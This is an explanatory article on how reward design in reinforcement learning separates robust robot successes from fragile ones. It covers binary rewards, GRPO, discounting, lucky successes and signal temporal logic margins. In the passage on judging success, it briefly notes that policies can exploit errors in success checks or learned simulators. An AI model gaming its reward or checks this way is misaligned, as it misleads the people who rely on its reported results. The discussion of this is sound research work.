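# Rewarding reliable success in reinforcement learning: how reward design separates robust from fragile successes

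## What a success reward records and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by attempting it, receiving a numerical score called a reward, and shifting its behaviour toward whatever scored well. The reward often records only whether an attempt succeeded, so a steady success earns the same amount as one that nearly failed. A designer who wants dependable behaviour has to decide whether the reward should also distinguish between the two, and if so, what it should measure. Most work on this question comes from robotics, where a near-failure leaves physical traces such as a slip, a hard contact or a narrow gap.

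### One cup, two attempts

A robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. On one attempt, it grips the cup firmly around the middle, lifts it and sets it down well back from the edge. On another, it grips the cup too close to the rim. The cup slips halfway through the lift, the gripper catches it by the last centimetre, and the cup ends up in the same spot as before.

The arm's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses its next movement from its sensor readings. Running the policy once from start to finish produces a trajectory, or rollout, which is the full sequence of observations and actions. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives the standard definitions of the remaining terms. Each step of a trajectory has a reward, and the return is the sum of those rewards. The value of a situation is the return the policy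 can expect from there onward. The advantage of an action is how much better things went after it than expected. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

If the reward is 1 for a cup on the shelf and 0 for anything else, both attempts have a return of 1. The expected return then equals the probability of success, so maximizing it maximizes the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses this setup to train robots, with one reward of 0 or 1 per episode. An arm that makes 60 steady placements, 30 late catches and 10 drops in 100 attempts has a success rate of 90%, the same as an arm that makes 90 steady placements and 10 drops.

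### How the score changes the policy

For every action in a trajectory, policy-gradient methods compute the change to the network's parameters that would make the action more probable, then multiply that change by a coefficient derived from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes a whole family of training methods in this form. A positive coefficient makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the coefficient's size determines how far the parameters move. If the coefficient depends only on the final outcome, the rim grip gets the same one as the middle grip. The catch that followed the rim grip gets it too, so the update cannot distinguish the bad grip from the catch, which may well be worth learning.

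Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for language models, derives the coefficient by comparison. An older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate value and supply the baseline. GRPO drops the critic. It runs the policy several times from the same starting point, scores each attempt, and computes

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

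In outcome-only training, every action in an attempt receives the same advantage. If six of eight attempts at the cup succeed, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The late catch gets the same +0.58 as the steady placements. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

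Such ties slow training as well as discarding information. In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) calculate that a policy with a 90% success rate, trained in groups of eight, needs about 1.76 times as many rollouts per usable group as it would under a reward that never ties. *PolicyTrim* (2026) describes how, in robot training, rewards within a group stop varying once the success rate is high, and learning stagnates. By then, most of the remaining differences between attempts are among the successes, and a 1-or-0 reward gives all of those the same score.

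A critic partly corrects this. If it has learned that slipping cups often end up on the floor, its value estimate falls when the cup slips and rises when the robot catches it, so individual actions get different advantages even though the reward is still 1 or 0. Amin and colleagues' value estimates behave roughly this way, dropping where the robot makes a mistake. GRPO is also not clearly the better choice for robots. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) tried more than one version of GRPO and found that it consistently did worse than PPO.

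Much of the recent evidence on robot rewards concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), policies that map camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions. They start from a network already trained on images and text. In *Cortex 2.0*, Aida, Amer and colleagues (2026) trace this design to RT-2, which showed that knowledge from internet-scale data carries over to robot control. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, output actions as discrete tokens, as a language model does with words, while others produce continuous movements directly. The model of Amin and colleagues takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and a prompt such as "make me an espresso", and outputs joint angles and gripper commands at 50 Hz. VLAs first learn by imitating human demonstrations, which limits them to roughly the quality of the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to get past that limit.

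### Margin, success probability and the look of the motion

The late catch seems worse than the steady placement because a small disturbance would have turned it into a drop. The reliability margin of an execution is the amount of disturbance it could have absorbed and still succeeded. Measuring it requires choosing a kind of disturbance, such as a sideways tug in newtons or an error in the estimated position of the cup in millimetres. The margin is the largest size *d* such that the execution succeeds under every disturbance of that kind up to *d*. A firm grip around the middle might withstand a tug of 5 newtons, and a grip on the last centimetre only 0.5 newtons. A robust success has a large margin, and a fragile success has a small one.

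An execution can be robust to tugs and fragile to bad lighting, so engineers need to specify which kind of disturbance a margin refers to. What counts as a "small" disturbance depends on the conditions the robot will meet in use. Sensors can't record the margin because it depends on what would have happened under disturbances that didn't occur. Engineers have to compute it from a model of the task or estimate it by running the task again with disturbances added.

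Success probability belongs to a policy in a given set of conditions, and a single trajectory does not have one in this sense. The two quantities are related. If disturbances of random size strike during use, an execution succeeds when its disturbance stays within its margin, and the policy's success probability is the average chance of that over the executions it produces. In a quiet laboratory where nothing ever tugs at the cup, a policy with thin margins can succeed every time. Move it to a warehouse with vibrating shelves and the rate falls. Another policy might succeed on only 70% of attempts, all with wide margins, because it misreads the instruction on the other 30%. (Where disturbances do occur during training, thin margins produce failures, and a binary reward counts those.)

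Execution quality covers the measurable features of how the robot did the task: smoothness, contact force, time taken and number of retries. Deng and colleagues, for example, measure the largest force on any object the robot was not supposed to touch. Quality can change independently of success. In *SmoothVLA*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OpenVLA on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, and measured jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. The version trained by imitation averaged 0.374 m/s³. The version trained further by reinforcement learning on success averaged 0.402, about 7% more, although they credit this kind of training with better generalization. They also argue that smoothness matters for function, since abrupt commands can require more torque than the motors can deliver and can make the arm vibrate. This is a good reason to suspect that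 jerky motion sometimes goes with a thin margin, but jerk does not measure the margin itself.

A robust success can look bad. Suppose an arm carries the cup in stop-and-start jolts, but with a firm grip and 20 centimetres of clearance on every side. Someone could bump the table and the cup would still reach the shelf. A penalty on jerk would lower the score of this success even though it is robust. The penalty might still be useful for reducing wear on the gearbox, which is a separate goal from robustness.

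An arm might also move past a vase in a smooth curve, 1 millimetre from the glass. Its jerk is low and its reward is 1. A position-estimate error that brought the arm 2 millimetres closer to the vase would cause a collision, so the success is fragile to position error. If the vase never moves and the arm repeats its path to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, the policy may still succeed on almost every attempt, but the small margin makes a collision more likely when conditions change.

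The slip and catch is harder to classify. Suppose the policy has slipped like this many times in training and now saves the cup in 98 of 100 slips. The recording still looks alarming, with a delay and a sudden spike in grip force. Whether the success was fragile depends on what one holds fixed when imagining the disturbance. If the slip came a few hundredths of a second earlier and the robot replayed the same motor commands, the gripper would probably close on air. If the policy could respond to the earlier slip, it would close the gripper earlier too. The second test seems better for a robot that acts on its sensors, because the policy will be able to respond in use. By that test, a practised recovery can have a wide margin, while a lucky catch that looks identical on video can have almost none. The two differ in recoverability, the probability that the current policy still succeeds when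 it continues from a given state, here the moment when the cup begins to slide. A single recording does not reveal that probability. Even the practised policy would do better not to slip, since it loses 2 cups in every 100 slips.

### Why designers keep the plain reward

Binary success rewards are popular despite how much a 1 or a 0 leaves out. *PolicyTrim* says that existing GRPO methods for VLAs "universally rely on binary success rewards". That is a fair description of common practice, but "universally" is a little too strong because *SmoothVLA* had already added a jerk term.

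One attraction of a success reward is that it specifies only the goal. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that the true measure of a task is often just 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It quotes Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which describes the reward as a way to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A term for smoothness or grip force specifies how to do the task, so whoever adds it has to show that it serves the goal.

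The reward is also easy to specify. Amin and colleagues build theirs from one success label per episode and use the same scheme for folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Their reward also subtracts 1 for every time step, so it doesn't depend on outcome alone. The label can include some quality requirements. For example, an espresso attempt fails if the robot drops the portafilter or spills the coffee. Such requirements change which attempts count as successes, but attempts with the same label still receive the same outcome reward.

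The strongest consideration is probably that hand-made reward terms often go wrong. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to write rewards for a small grid world in which an agent must keep itself fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. For example, if the agent gets as much reward for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed, its best policy is to stand at the water and drink. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over the whole episode. A bonus for every smooth step in moving the cup could fail in the same way, because the agent could collect more reward by hovering gently in front of the shelf until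 time runs out.

On a real robot, a person or a program has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), who built the RoboReward benchmark for automatic judges, note that rewards there typically require either laborious human labelling or "brittle, handcrafted objectives". Learned judges also make mistakes. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model too readily judged attempts successful when asked directly. The researchers then counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and false positives on 40 hand-labelled trajectories dropped substantially. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *WoVR* that a policy trained inside a learned video simulator can come to exploit grasps that succeed only in the simulation. An outcome reward leaves less to exploit than a sum of hand-made terms, but the policy can still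 exploit errors in the success check.

Sparse rewards are also hard to learn from, and Booth and colleagues wrote in 2023 that practitioners rarely used them for that reason. VLAs have eased this problem somewhat, because a policy that has already learned from demonstrations sometimes succeeds from the start, so some of its early groups contain both successes and failures for GRPO to compare. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that standard GRPO gets no learning signal when every attempt fails.

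## When a pass-or-fail reward favours reliable behaviour, and when it cannot

A simple argument suggests that a plain success reward already favours robust behaviour. With no discounting of later rewards, a policy that succeeds with probability *p* has

expected reward = 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*

and the policy with the highest expected reward is the policy with the highest *p*.

This is a serious objection to margin terms. The arm that saves 98 of every 100 slipping cups earns no reward for the other two, so maximizing the pass-or-fail reward would remove the slip without anyone having to define a good grip. A bonus for grip force could instead favour an arm that squeezes hard but succeeds less often.

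*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) proves that the equality also holds for more complicated tasks, whose goals have conditions that extend over time, such as reaching a target before the episode ends without ever colliding. The method tracks these conditions with a small state machine and gives a reward of 1 at the end if all of them held.

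*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that dividing by the spread of rewards in each group makes GRPO maximize an increasing function of *p* instead of *p* itself. This leaves the best policy for a single task unchanged. For very large groups, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the function as 2 arcsin √*p*, so going from 99% to 100% success adds about as much as going from 50% to 60%. When one network has to trade off several tasks, this creates an unusually strong incentive to remove rare failures. In groups of eight, most of the effect disappears, and a percentage point near 100% adds only about 1.4 times as much as one near 50%.

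The argument is sound, but it applies only to success under the training conditions, with an undiscounted reward. It also does not show whether training can find the best policy from a limited number of attempts.

### Training conditions that are too mild

Suppose an arm can carry a cup past a vase by a narrow route with 2 cm of clearance or a wide route with 10 cm. The arm's sideways error follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and an attempt fails if the error towards the vase exceeds the clearance.

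| Spread of the error (standard deviation) | Failures on the narrow route | Failures on the wide route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 1 in 31,600 | practically none |
| 1 cm | 1 in 44 | practically none |
| 2 cm | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 3.5 million |

In a laboratory with a spread of 0.5 cm, the expected reward is 0.99997 for the narrow route and 1 for the wide route. The wide route is still optimal, but the difference rarely shows up in training. After 10,000 attempts on the narrow route, there is a 73% chance that the arm has never touched the vase. It would take about 95,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one collision. If the arm then moves to a warehouse where the spread is 2 cm, the narrow route succeeds only 84% of the time, while the wide route almost always succeeds.

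Testing under the same mild conditions won't reveal the problem either. Adalat and colleagues certify their policies with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed success rate can be from the true one. With 1,000 test episodes, the bound is 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a policy that succeeds every time is certified as at least 95.7% reliable. A tighter bound for policies that succeed in every test gives about 99.7%. Neither bound is nearly tight enough to distinguish the two routes.

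Training with a 2 cm spread would solve this problem because the narrow route would then lose 16% of its reward, but the designer would have to know in advance which disturbances to include.

### Discounting can favour a quick gamble

Many training set-ups multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step it takes to arrive. This can change which policy is best. Suppose a risky route takes 100 steps and succeeds half the time, while a safe route takes 200 steps and always succeeds. With γ = 0.99:

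risky route: 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.183

safe route: 1 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134

The best policy under this reward fails on half its attempts. The safe route wins only if γ is above about 0.993.

The harm from discounting depends on when the episode ends. Adalat and colleagues show that if every episode runs for the same number of steps and the reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the episode stops as soon as the robot succeeds, faster successes earn more. The paper also shows that a discount factor γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/*H*) is enough to keep the discounted return within ξ of the success probability in episodes of at most *H* steps. For a gap of one percentage point over 200 steps, this gives a γ of about 0.99995. Setting γ to exactly 1 removes the gap, and the return stays finite because the episode has a time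 limit.

Discounting does have a reasonable interpretation as a risk of interruption. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes it as a probability of 1 − γ that the episode terminates at each step for reasons outside the agent's control. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) similarly treats a discounted success reward as the probability of reaching the target before a random deadline. On this reading, 0.134 is still a success probability, but it applies when 87% of 200-step attempts are interrupted. A robot that really faces a 1% risk of shutdown at every step should take the risky route. If the designer chose 0.99 out of habit, the reward is based on a shutdown risk that the robot doesn't face.

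With γ close enough to 1, discounting works mainly as a tie-break. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, derive the approximation

discounted return ≈ *p* × [1 − (1 − γ)(*L* − 1)]

where *L* is the average length of a successful attempt. As γ approaches 1, the success probability dominates, and length decides only between policies that are equally successful. They tested this on language models solving mathematics problems, discounting the reward for every token of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the average response of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 218 to 170 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. The match in accuracy is partly a result of how they chose γ, since they considered only settings that did at least as well as undiscounted training on the training problems. In a separate sweep with a smaller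 model, heavier discounting shortened the answers further but could reduce accuracy.

Rewarding speed can favour a route with less safety margin. In the laboratory with the 0.5 cm spread, the narrow and wide routes are almost tied before discounting. If the wide route takes one extra step, a discount factor γ of 0.99 reduces its return by 1%, which is over 300 times the narrow route's loss from collisions. The wide route would have the higher return only if γ were above about 0.99997. Subtracting a fixed amount for every time step, as Amin and colleagues do, also favours the shorter route.

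The problem can persist even as γ approaches 1 if the task never ends and the agent earns a reward every time it reaches a required state. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) gives an example with two actions. Action A always works and earns an average of 0.5 per step. Action B earns 1 per step with probability α, but otherwise traps the agent permanently. The agent earns more on average by choosing B whenever α is above 0.5, although A never fails. *DeepLTL* (2024) has a similar example in which the risky action has a 1% chance of trapping the agent. The proposed remedy, eventual discounting, reduces the reward with each visit to the required state and ignores the time between visits, so A is no longer penalised for being slower.

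### Groups in which every attempt succeeds

Even when the reliable policy is the optimum, the training method needs failures to find it. *SPPO* (2026) writes out the GRPO advantage for a 1-or-0 reward. If a fraction *p̂* of the group succeeds,

advantage of a success = √((1 − *p̂*) ÷ *p̂*)

advantage of a failure = −√(*p̂* ÷ (1 − *p̂*))

With seven successes and one failure, each success gets an advantage of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65, so a rare failure has a large effect on the update when it appears. In a group of eight successes, every advantage is zero, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that implementations usually skip such groups.

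Groups in which every attempt succeeds become common as the policy improves. At a 90% success rate, 43% of groups of eight contain no failure. The share rises to 92% at a 99% success rate and to over 99% at 99.9%. If the arm always takes the narrow route in the laboratory, only about one group in 3,950 contains a collision. The other groups may include attempts that passed within a millimetre of the vase, but those attempts have no effect on the policy. Adding a quality term would give successful attempts different rewards, although GRPO's normalization can then magnify trivial differences in quality.

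The policy also has to try the reliable behaviour often enough to learn it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models playing a text puzzle. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is usually more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the models saw this switch to the hammer in the games they learned from before reinforcement learning.

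When the switch appeared in 1 in 23 such decisions, 21 of 30 training runs learned to make it. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning made the switch rarer in those runs, because using the key was still rewarded in other games. Whether a run learned the switch depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. A run had an even chance of learning it when that number was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 rate.

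These were tiny models in an artificial world, so the figure of 35 probably won't carry over to robots. The underlying difficulty should carry over, because GRPO will still need both successes and failures within a group. If the human demonstrators nearly always took the narrow route, the robot will rarely try the wide one. In the laboratory, most groups that include the wide route will contain only successes, so the policy will learn nothing from them.

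### Lucky successes in small samples

An attempt can succeed by luck, and its actions then get full credit. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, GRPO gives every action in it an advantage of +2.65, whether the success came from skill or luck. Coding agents have a similar problem when a faulty program happens to pass its tests. Luck averages out over enough attempts, because an action that works 10% of the time earns the reward only 10% of the time, but training updates the policy long before it has that many attempts.

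Learning from the final outcome alone can take exponentially more attempts than learning from a reward at each step. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues construct a two-step problem where this happens. They also find that outcome feedback can be just as efficient in better-behaved problems, so the two-step problem is a worst case.

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines lucky successes in language agents. It starts from GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that finds states that several attempts share. GiGPO compares what happened after each attempt left the shared state and gives each action taken there its own additional advantage. This feedback is more detailed than one score for the whole attempt, but each comparison can rest on very few examples.

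In one illustration, eight attempts reach the same state. Seven take action A, of which six succeed, and one takes action B and succeeds. A success returns 1 and a failure returns 0, so the mean return is 7/8. GiGPO gives B an extra advantage of +0.38, while the extra advantages for A average −0.05. The update therefore favours B over A, even though B was tried only once.

Li and colleagues calculate how often this happens. If A appears *m* times and B once, the probability that B succeeds while A has at least one failure is

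*p*(B) × (1 − *p*(A)^*m*)

where *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the true success rates. If A really works 90% of the time and B 50%, B comes out ahead in 26% of such groups.

They conclude that GiGPO can systematically over-reward lucky actions, but this calculation leaves out the cases in which B fails and gets a large negative advantage. Averaged over both outcomes in this example, B's advantage is about 1.1 lower than A's, so the updates still favour A in the long run. The problem looks more like noise than a lasting bias towards lucky actions. Noise can still make training unstable, and they report large swings in reward late in GiGPO's training.

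The paper's estimate of how the problem grows is weaker than it looks. Its proxy for lucky successes is GiGPO's overall success rate on validation tasks, which rises from 0.125 at the start of training to 0.883 at step 150. The reasoning is that a more capable agent can more often recover from a bad action, so a bad action tried once is more likely to end in success. This is plausible, but the proxy doesn't count lucky successes, and it would rise in any training run that went well. A more direct measurement is the proportion of shared states with uneven evidence, where the agent tried one action repeatedly and may have tried others only once, which rose from 9% to 28%.

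Their correction is called Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO). It pulls the average return of each action towards the average for the state:

calibrated return = (*n* × action's average + κ × state's average) ÷ (*n* + κ)

Here *n* is the number of times the agent tried the action, and κ is 2 in the experiments. An action tried once moves two thirds of the way to the state's average, while one tried many times barely moves. ECPO then multiplies the resulting advantage by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, which is low when attempts that took the same action ended very differently.

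The formulas don't fully achieve this in the example of A and B. The calibration cuts B's lead over the state's average from 0.125 to 0.042. ECPO then divides by the spread of the calibrated returns, which has also shrunk, so B's advantage is +1.34, higher than under GiGPO. The reliability weight would be only 0.02, which would remove nearly all of this advantage. However, the experiments used a minimum weight of 0.5 for states that passed a few basic checks, which would leave B with +0.67. Over whole training runs, the calibration reduced the spread of these advantages by 28% to 40% at the points Li and colleagues report, so the example may be unrepresentative.

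ECPO performed better than GiGPO overall. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success rose from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points. The smaller model's success on one type of ALFWorld task fell from 91.7% to 81.7%. These figures are averages over three training runs. Enlarging GiGPO's groups from eight attempts to ten raised its ALFWorld score to 90.6%, so more data provides part of the same benefit. The experiments measured success rates, which can improve without the agent becoming more robust to new disturbances.

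### Imitating successes and counting on luck

Another common way to use a pass-or-fail reward is to collect attempts, discard the failures and train the policy to imitate the rest. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses what this does when data are unlimited. By Bayes' rule, in any given state,

new probability of an action = old probability × (success rate after that action ÷ average success rate in that state)

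Suppose the arm initially chooses the narrow and wide routes equally often. In the warehouse, the narrow route succeeds 84% of the time and the wide route nearly 100%. One round of imitation there raises the probability of choosing the wide route from 50% to 54%, and the overall success rate from 92.1% to 92.8%. Repeated rounds would keep moving the arm towards the wide route. In the laboratory, one round raises the probability of choosing the wide route from 50% to only 50.0008%, so imitation is as ineffective there as GRPO.

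Russo proves that the size of the improvement depends on how much success rates differ between the actions the policy already tries. The exact measure, which he calls action-influence, is the variance of those success rates divided by the square of their mean. It is 0.0074 for the two routes in the warehouse, which matches the relative gain from 92.1% to 92.8%, and about 0.00000000025 in the laboratory. He also proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. When it fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged.

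This guarantee holds even when attempts succeed partly through luck. A policy that imitates successful attempts can copy their good actions but "cannot re-create the luck", so with unlimited data, an action gains probability only if it succeeds more often than the average action in that state. The result also applies to ordinary policy-gradient training, because one imitation step on fresh data moves the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. The guarantee does not extend to small datasets, where a lucky action can still look good.

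Luck becomes a bigger problem when the designer turns a task's score into a pass or fail by setting a threshold. Earlier researchers had described policies trained on very high thresholds as "counting on luck", and Russo explains why with a choice between 100 options. One option reliably scores around 0.9. The other 99 are volatile, averaging 0.5 but tending to score either very high or very low. With a pass mark of 0.8, the reliable option passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one passes about 30% of the time, so imitating the passes favours the reliable option. With a pass mark of 0.99, the reliable option passes only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%, so imitation favours the volatile options and the average score falls.

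Russo describes how to turn scores into passes without this effect by labelling each attempt a success at random, with a probability equal to its score. An attempt that scores 0.9 then passes 90% of the time, and the policy with the highest pass rate also has the highest average score. The signal is weaker than with a moderately high threshold, which separates the reliable option from the others more sharply and produced faster improvement in his example.

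A robot's success criterion can contain the same kind of threshold. Suppose an attempt counts as a success only if the cup reaches the shelf within 2 seconds. A steady motion that always takes 2.1 seconds would earn nothing. A reckless motion that takes 1.9 seconds but drops the cup nine times in ten would earn 0.1 on average, so the reward would favour it, even with unlimited data and no discounting.

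## Margins computed from a formal task specification

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on measured quantities over time. A program can use a single STL formula to compute both whether an attempt succeeded and the margin by which it met or missed the requirements. A designer can use this margin, rather than only success or failure, as a reward.

### Writing a task as a formula

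An STL formula is built from predicates, which are inequalities on a recorded signal, such as "the distance to the wall is at least 0.5 m". The designer joins predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators that refer to time. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment in a time window, and "eventually" requires it to hold at some moment in the window. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. Operators can be nested, as in "always, for the next minute, eventually within 4 s, the robot is at the charger", which means that the robot must keep coming back to the charger.

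Suppose a robot has to reach a goal within 10 s and always stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. If the goal is a disc with a radius of 0.3 m, the formula is

eventually[0, 10 s] (distance to goal centre ≤ 0.3 m) and always[0, 10 s] (distance to wall ≥ 0.5 m)

The STL robustness of a trajectory is a signed number, positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. It follows from a few rules, applied from the inside of the formula outwards:

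| Part of the formula | Score |
|---|---|
| signal ≤ limit | limit − signal |
| signal ≥ limit | signal − limit |
| not A | −(score of A) |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the smallest score of A in the window |
| eventually A | the largest score of A in the window |
| A until B | the best available moment for B, scored by the smaller of B's score then and A's lowest score up to then |

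Here are distances in metres from two trajectories, with a reading every 2 s:

| Time | Wide path: to goal | Wide path: to wall | Tight path: to goal | Tight path: to wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 s | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 s | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| 8 s | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 s | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

On the wide path, the robot ends 0.05 m from the centre of the goal, so "eventually" scores 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. It never comes closer than 0.8 m to the wall, so "always" scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The STL robustness is the smaller of the two scores, 0.25. On the tight path, the scores are 0.2 and 0.02, so the robustness is 0.02. A binary check would give both paths a 1.

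Moving the robot by some distance changes its distance to the wall or the goal by at most that amount. The wide path would therefore still satisfy the formula if every recorded position were wrong by up to 0.25 m, while an error of just over 0.02 m could put the tight path too close to the wall. STL robustness is a reliability margin for position errors along a fixed path, and it does not account for how the policy would respond to a push.

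The score also depends only on the signals in the formula. If the specification for the cup from the first section mentioned only where the cup ends up, the rim grip and the middle grip would get the same STL robustness.

### Success probability and expected robustness

In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) proposed training a robot to maximize STL robustness. Their simulated robot crosses a map of square regions by moving up, down, left or right, with a slight random error in the angle of each move. For each task, they trained one policy to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula and another to maximize the expected STL robustness.

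They used a version of Q-learning, a method that learns a table of how good each action is in each state. Ordinary Q-learning adds the current reward to the value of the next state. That doesn't suit STL, where the score is the largest or smallest value over time instead of a sum. Jones and colleagues therefore waited until the end of each episode and worked backwards through it. For an "eventually" task, they moved each entry in the table towards

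max(score of the last few steps, γ × value of the next state)

where γ is the discount factor. The score is 1 or 0 when training for success probability, and the STL robustness when training for expected robustness. "Always" tasks use a minimum instead. They proved that this converges to the best policy if γ is below 1 and the learning rate shrinks suitably, although the experiments used a γ of 1 and a fixed learning rate.

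In the reaching task, the robot had to enter a blue region within 20 time units and then not return to any blue region for 4 units. In the patrol task, it had to enter both a blue and a green region every 4 units over 12 units. Training lasted 300 episodes for the reaching task and 1,200 for the patrol task.

| Task | Trained to maximize | Test runs satisfying the formula | Mean STL robustness (standard deviation) |
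|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | success probability | 100% | 0.229 (0.102) |
| Reaching | expected robustness | 100% | 0.262 (0.100) |
| Patrol | success probability | 0% | −0.643 (0.208) |
| Patrol | expected robustness | 100% | 0.105 (0.074) |

Jones and colleagues conclude that maximizing robustness did better on both measures. This is true of the patrol task, but in the reaching task both policies always succeeded, and the only gain was a 14% higher average score. They explain the similar results by saying that a robot deep inside a region is more likely to stay there and also scores higher. That explanation would fit a task of staying in the region, but their formula requires the robot to leave.

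With unlimited training, the policy trained for success probability would have completed the patrol at least as reliably as the one trained on the STL score. In 1,200 episodes, however, it apparently never found a workable cycle. A patrol that just missed its deadline earned 0, the same as aimless wandering, so the search was essentially random until the first success. Under the STL score, a near miss earned a less negative score than wandering, which led the policy towards better cycles.

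The large gain in the patrol task therefore came from ranking failures, not from distinguishing robust successes from fragile ones. Ranking failures is still an advantage when successes are rare. If the formula is impossible to satisfy, every policy has a success probability of 0, so maximizing that probability makes the choice of policy arbitrary, while maximizing robustness finds the policy that comes closest to satisfying the formula. The reaching task is better evidence about successes, and the improvement there was modest. Each comparison also used only one trained policy per objective.

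### When the two objectives disagree

Maximizing the probability of success counts every success equally, whatever its margin, while maximizing expected robustness makes the average margin as large as possible. The two objectives lead to different policies whenever the largest average margin can be reached only by succeeding less often.

A robot that has to reach a large disc might have two routes. The first always leaves it 0.1 m inside the edge. The second leaves it 1 m inside the edge on nine attempts out of ten and 0.1 m outside it on the tenth.

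sure route: success probability 100%, expected robustness 0.1

risky route: success probability 90%, expected robustness 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.89

Severe failures can also change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy fails on 10% of attempts by 0.01 m, another fails on 2% by 5 m, and both have a robustness of 0.1 when they succeed. Expected robustness is 0.089 for the first and −0.002 for the second, so the first ranks higher despite failing five times as often. That ranking may be right if a 5 m error would be dangerous, but the designer should choose it knowingly.

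Jones and colleagues offer a proof that, for "eventually" tasks, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest success probability. It assumes that scores are bounded, that each short sequence of regions either always or never meets the inner requirement, and that sequences closer to success, or deeper inside it, tend to score higher. The proof seems to have a gap, because it shows that expected robustness rises with success probability if the typical depth of the successes stays fixed, but switching policies can change both depth and probability. The disc example appears to meet all three assumptions, yet maximizing expected robustness still leads to a different route than maximizing success probability.

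In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) avoid maximizing expected robustness because, they warn, doing so may favour policies that do very well on a small share of trajectories but often violate the specification on the rest.

### Keeping track of the past

In the patrol task, whether a robot should head for the green region depends on how recently it was there. The current state doesn't include that history, but most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the state contains everything that matters for future rewards.

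Jones and colleagues handled this by treating the last few regions as one state, with just enough history to check the inner part of the formula. The number of such states grows quickly with the length of the history. On a 6-by-6 grid with up to five options per step, there are at most 36 × 5³ = 4,500 four-step histories, but about 70 million ten-step ones. The method also applies only to formulas with a single "always" or "eventually" around a short inner requirement.

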